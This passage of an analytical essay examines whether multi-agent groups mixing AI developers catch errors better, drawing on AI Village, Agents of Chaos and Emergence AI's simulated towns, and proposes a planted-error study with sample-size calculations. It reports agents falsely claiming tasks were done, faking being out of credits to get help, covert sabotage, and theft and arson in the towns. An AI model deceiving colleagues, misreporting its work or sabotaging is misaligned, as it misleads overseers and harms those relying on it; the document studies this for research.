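The organisers have also given Village goals to single agents, which were typically about as effective as the whole Village. A single agent has no colleague to catch its errors or mislead it. If it does as well as the group, perhaps the Village loses about as much from spreading errors as it gains from catching them, or perhaps neither makes much difference. Tekofsky gives no figures for these trials and doesn't mention a count of false statements, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

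The saboteur game of March 2026 came closest to an experiment with planted errors, because dice rolls determined which agents would attempt sabotage without the others noticing. But the attempts were few and not independent. Tekofsky reports that the two agents she counts as successful saboteurs succeeded only on their second try, after learning from their own and other agents' attempts. The group's success at catching sabotage on the first day would therefore be a poor guide to its success on the last.

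### Failures that nobody would have thought to test

A defender of the Village could reply that it is too early to count. Kozobarich cites recent work on "open-world evaluations", according to which researchers need long, qualitatively rich settings to understand how groups of agents will function in real workplaces. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, a donor says they gave $100,000 because the Village is a "qualitative benchmark" of what agents can do and tend to do.

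Single episodes can reveal failures that test designers would probably not think to look for. In one, an agent told to look up a list created an empty one and so convinced its colleagues that the list existed. In another, a group of agents talked itself out of believing a saboteur's confession. Both failures took many steps, and the first took days, so a test that asks one question at a time could not have produced them. Once somebody has seen such a failure, others can build a test for it.

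A single episode is also stronger evidence when the same failure turns up elsewhere. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had tools and could communicate with several people. In several of the eleven case studies they wrote up, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. DeepSeek made the same kind of false report in its GitHub comments. The failure is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the Village's software, though two collections of cases aren't enough to estimate how often it happens.

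The reply fails when someone treats the most memorable case as typical or treats a gap in the record as evidence. No account describes Gemini 2.5 Pro objecting to the Heifer claim, which is a reason to search the chat log but isn't a finding about Gemini models.

### Emergence AI's five towns

In spring 2026 Emergence AI, a start-up that makes AI for businesses, did run single-family groups alongside a mixed one. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns with ten agents each. In each of four towns, all the agents used the same model. The fifth had two Claudes, two GPTs, three Groks and three Geminis. Every town had the same ten roles, the same rules against theft and violence, and the same tools, including some for punching, stealing and arson. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out.

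The crime figures in the table come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's post about the project, and the survival figures and checked deceptions come from the paper.

| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

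Fortune (2026) reported a stable democracy without crime under Claude, and 183 crimes followed by extinction under Grok. Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" and found that its general character stayed the same while the numbers varied, but they publish only one representative run per town. They are more careful than Fortune and make no statistical claims about which model is better. In its post, the company says it makes no causal claims about the models.

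One run per town is a problem because the agents react to each other. The 683 crimes in the Gemini town are not independent observations, since one arson can lead to many acts of revenge. In the Grok town, the target of the first recorded punch punched back within the same minute, and by the end of the day five agents had broken the rules. If the first punch had missed, the same ten agents might have had a calmer week. Publishing the other runs would show whether this is so. The totals also depend on the counting method. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, while the company's post reports 352 crimes.

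The finding most relevant to mixed groups is that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but none in their own. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn bad norms from its neighbours. The evidence is three violations in 8,168 actions by two Claude agents. One of them, Kade, committed all three, threatening a Gemini agent called Flora once and stealing from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home.

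In the all-Claude town, the agent with Kade's role took 1,826 actions and committed no violations. At the mixed town's rate, we would expect 1.3 violations in that many actions, and none about a quarter of the time. The other nine agents in the all-Claude town also had clean records, so the difference between the towns may well be real. Kade may have learned a norm from its neighbours, or it may have reacted to a provocation that no agent in the all-Claude town faced, since nobody there burned down anyone's home.

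Crime and survival also don't measure whether agents catch errors. The Claude town had no crime but the most confirmed deceptions. In most of these deceptions, an agent said it was out of credits and asked for help while the town's ledger showed that it still had credits. A town could have no crime even if its residents believed every such appeal. Survival depends on earning credits and recharging in time, which an agent can do without questioning a colleague. None of the eleven indicators that Akkil and colleagues define records whether another agent exposed a false claim.

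Their logs may contain suitable episodes, though. In the mixed town, the agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux. The AI administrator marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for the arrival, and the two Claudes published a welcome letter. The researchers include a claim about Lux among those they confirmed to be false. Every agent's prompt listed the town's residents, so the agents could have noticed that Lux was missing. The administrator's note partly excuses them, much as the file called "export" partly excuses the Village agents.

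The audit of deceptions also shows that automatic counts of catches could be unreliable. A Gemini model first flagged 28 statements in the mixed town as deceptive, but the researchers could confirm only 12. Some of the others were true reports of theft or arson by another agent, which the model had classified as fabrications. That mistake would be especially serious in a study of error catching, which needs to count correct accusations. The model also counted a claim sent to five agents as five deceptions, so 29 flags in the Claude town came from only about six episodes.

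### A study that could answer the question

A researcher could find out whether catches are common with fairly little work, using existing transcripts. AI Village's dataset includes the chat, the agents' memories and every computer session with screenshots. The researcher could draw statements at random, check each against the screenshots and files, and see what other agents did about the false ones. If other agents had caught 30 of 100 false statements, the estimated catch rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, assuming the cases were independent. Finding out whether differences between model families cause catches would take an experiment.

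Such an experiment could use three models of different sizes from each of three developers, arranged in six groups of three agents.

| Group | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-family 1 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Single-family 2 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Single-family 3 | Google | Google | Google |
| Mixed 1 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| Mixed 2 | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
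| Mixed 3 | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Each of the nine models appears once in a single-family group and once in a mixed group, so if the mixed groups catch more errors, it can't be because they have stronger members.

Every run would start from the same saved state, with identical files, chat history, memory notes and copies of websites. The researchers would assign roles at random and give all agents the same instructions and tools. They would also give the agents neutral names, to prevent the confusion that the Village's Claudes showed about which of them had done what. If the researchers consider that confusion a drawback of single-family groups, they could keep the real names in half of the runs.

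The researchers would plant an error by editing one agent's memory before the run, for instance by changing an automatic reply into a confirmed booking. The agent would then pass on the claim as its own and might defend it. Each model should receive the planted error equally often in both kinds of group. The researchers would also plant surprising but true claims to measure false alarms.

People who don't know which kind of group they are reading would then code the transcripts. For each planted claim, they would record whether another agent saw it, adopted it or challenged it, and whether any correction lasted to the end of the run. A model's style may reveal its developer even when its name is removed, so the coders should also guess each agent's developer to test whether they were blind to the condition.

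As in Song's experiment, planted errors leave out the mistakes a model tends to make by itself, so the coders should also check a random sample of the agents' own statements.

The number of errors required depends on how large a difference the study should be able to detect. Suppose single-family groups catch 50% of planted errors and mixed groups 70%. The usual standard is a two-sided test with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average, each condition needs

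n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent errors. For 50% and 70% this gives about 93.

Errors in the same run are not independent, however. A group may check more carefully just after catching a false claim, or let everything pass once its members have settled into agreement. With m errors per run and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many errors. With ten errors per run and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The study then needs about 261 errors, or 27 runs, for each condition, which is nine runs for each of the six groups.

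Putting more errors into each run does little to reduce the number of runs needed. Fifty errors per run would reduce it from 27 to 21, and at this correlation no number of errors could reduce it below 19. A complete count of errors in the Village could not answer the question either, because the Village is one very long run and has no single-family group to compare with.

The real difference may also be smaller than twenty points. Chen's correlations implied that a reviewer from another developer would avoid the author's error 49% of the time, compared with 42% for a different model from the same developer. Detecting a seven-point difference would require a far larger study.

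| Catch rates to tell apart | Independent errors per condition | Errors at ten per run | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 261 | 27 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 1,087 | 109 |
| 42% and 49% | 794 | 2,224 | 223 |

Even if a study with 27 runs per condition found no difference, mixing developers could still have a modest benefit. Comparing the same planted claim in mixed and single-developer groups might somewhat reduce the number of runs needed, because the runs start from the same state.

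The smallest version looks affordable. Binksmith puts the Village's computing and infrastructure costs at roughly $10,000 a month in June 2026, when at least 15 agents ran for 20 hours a week. That is about $8 per agent-hour, so 54 eight-hour runs with three agents each would cost about $10,000. The 446 runs in the last row would cost over $80,000. Either way, the researchers would also have to pay people to read the transcripts.
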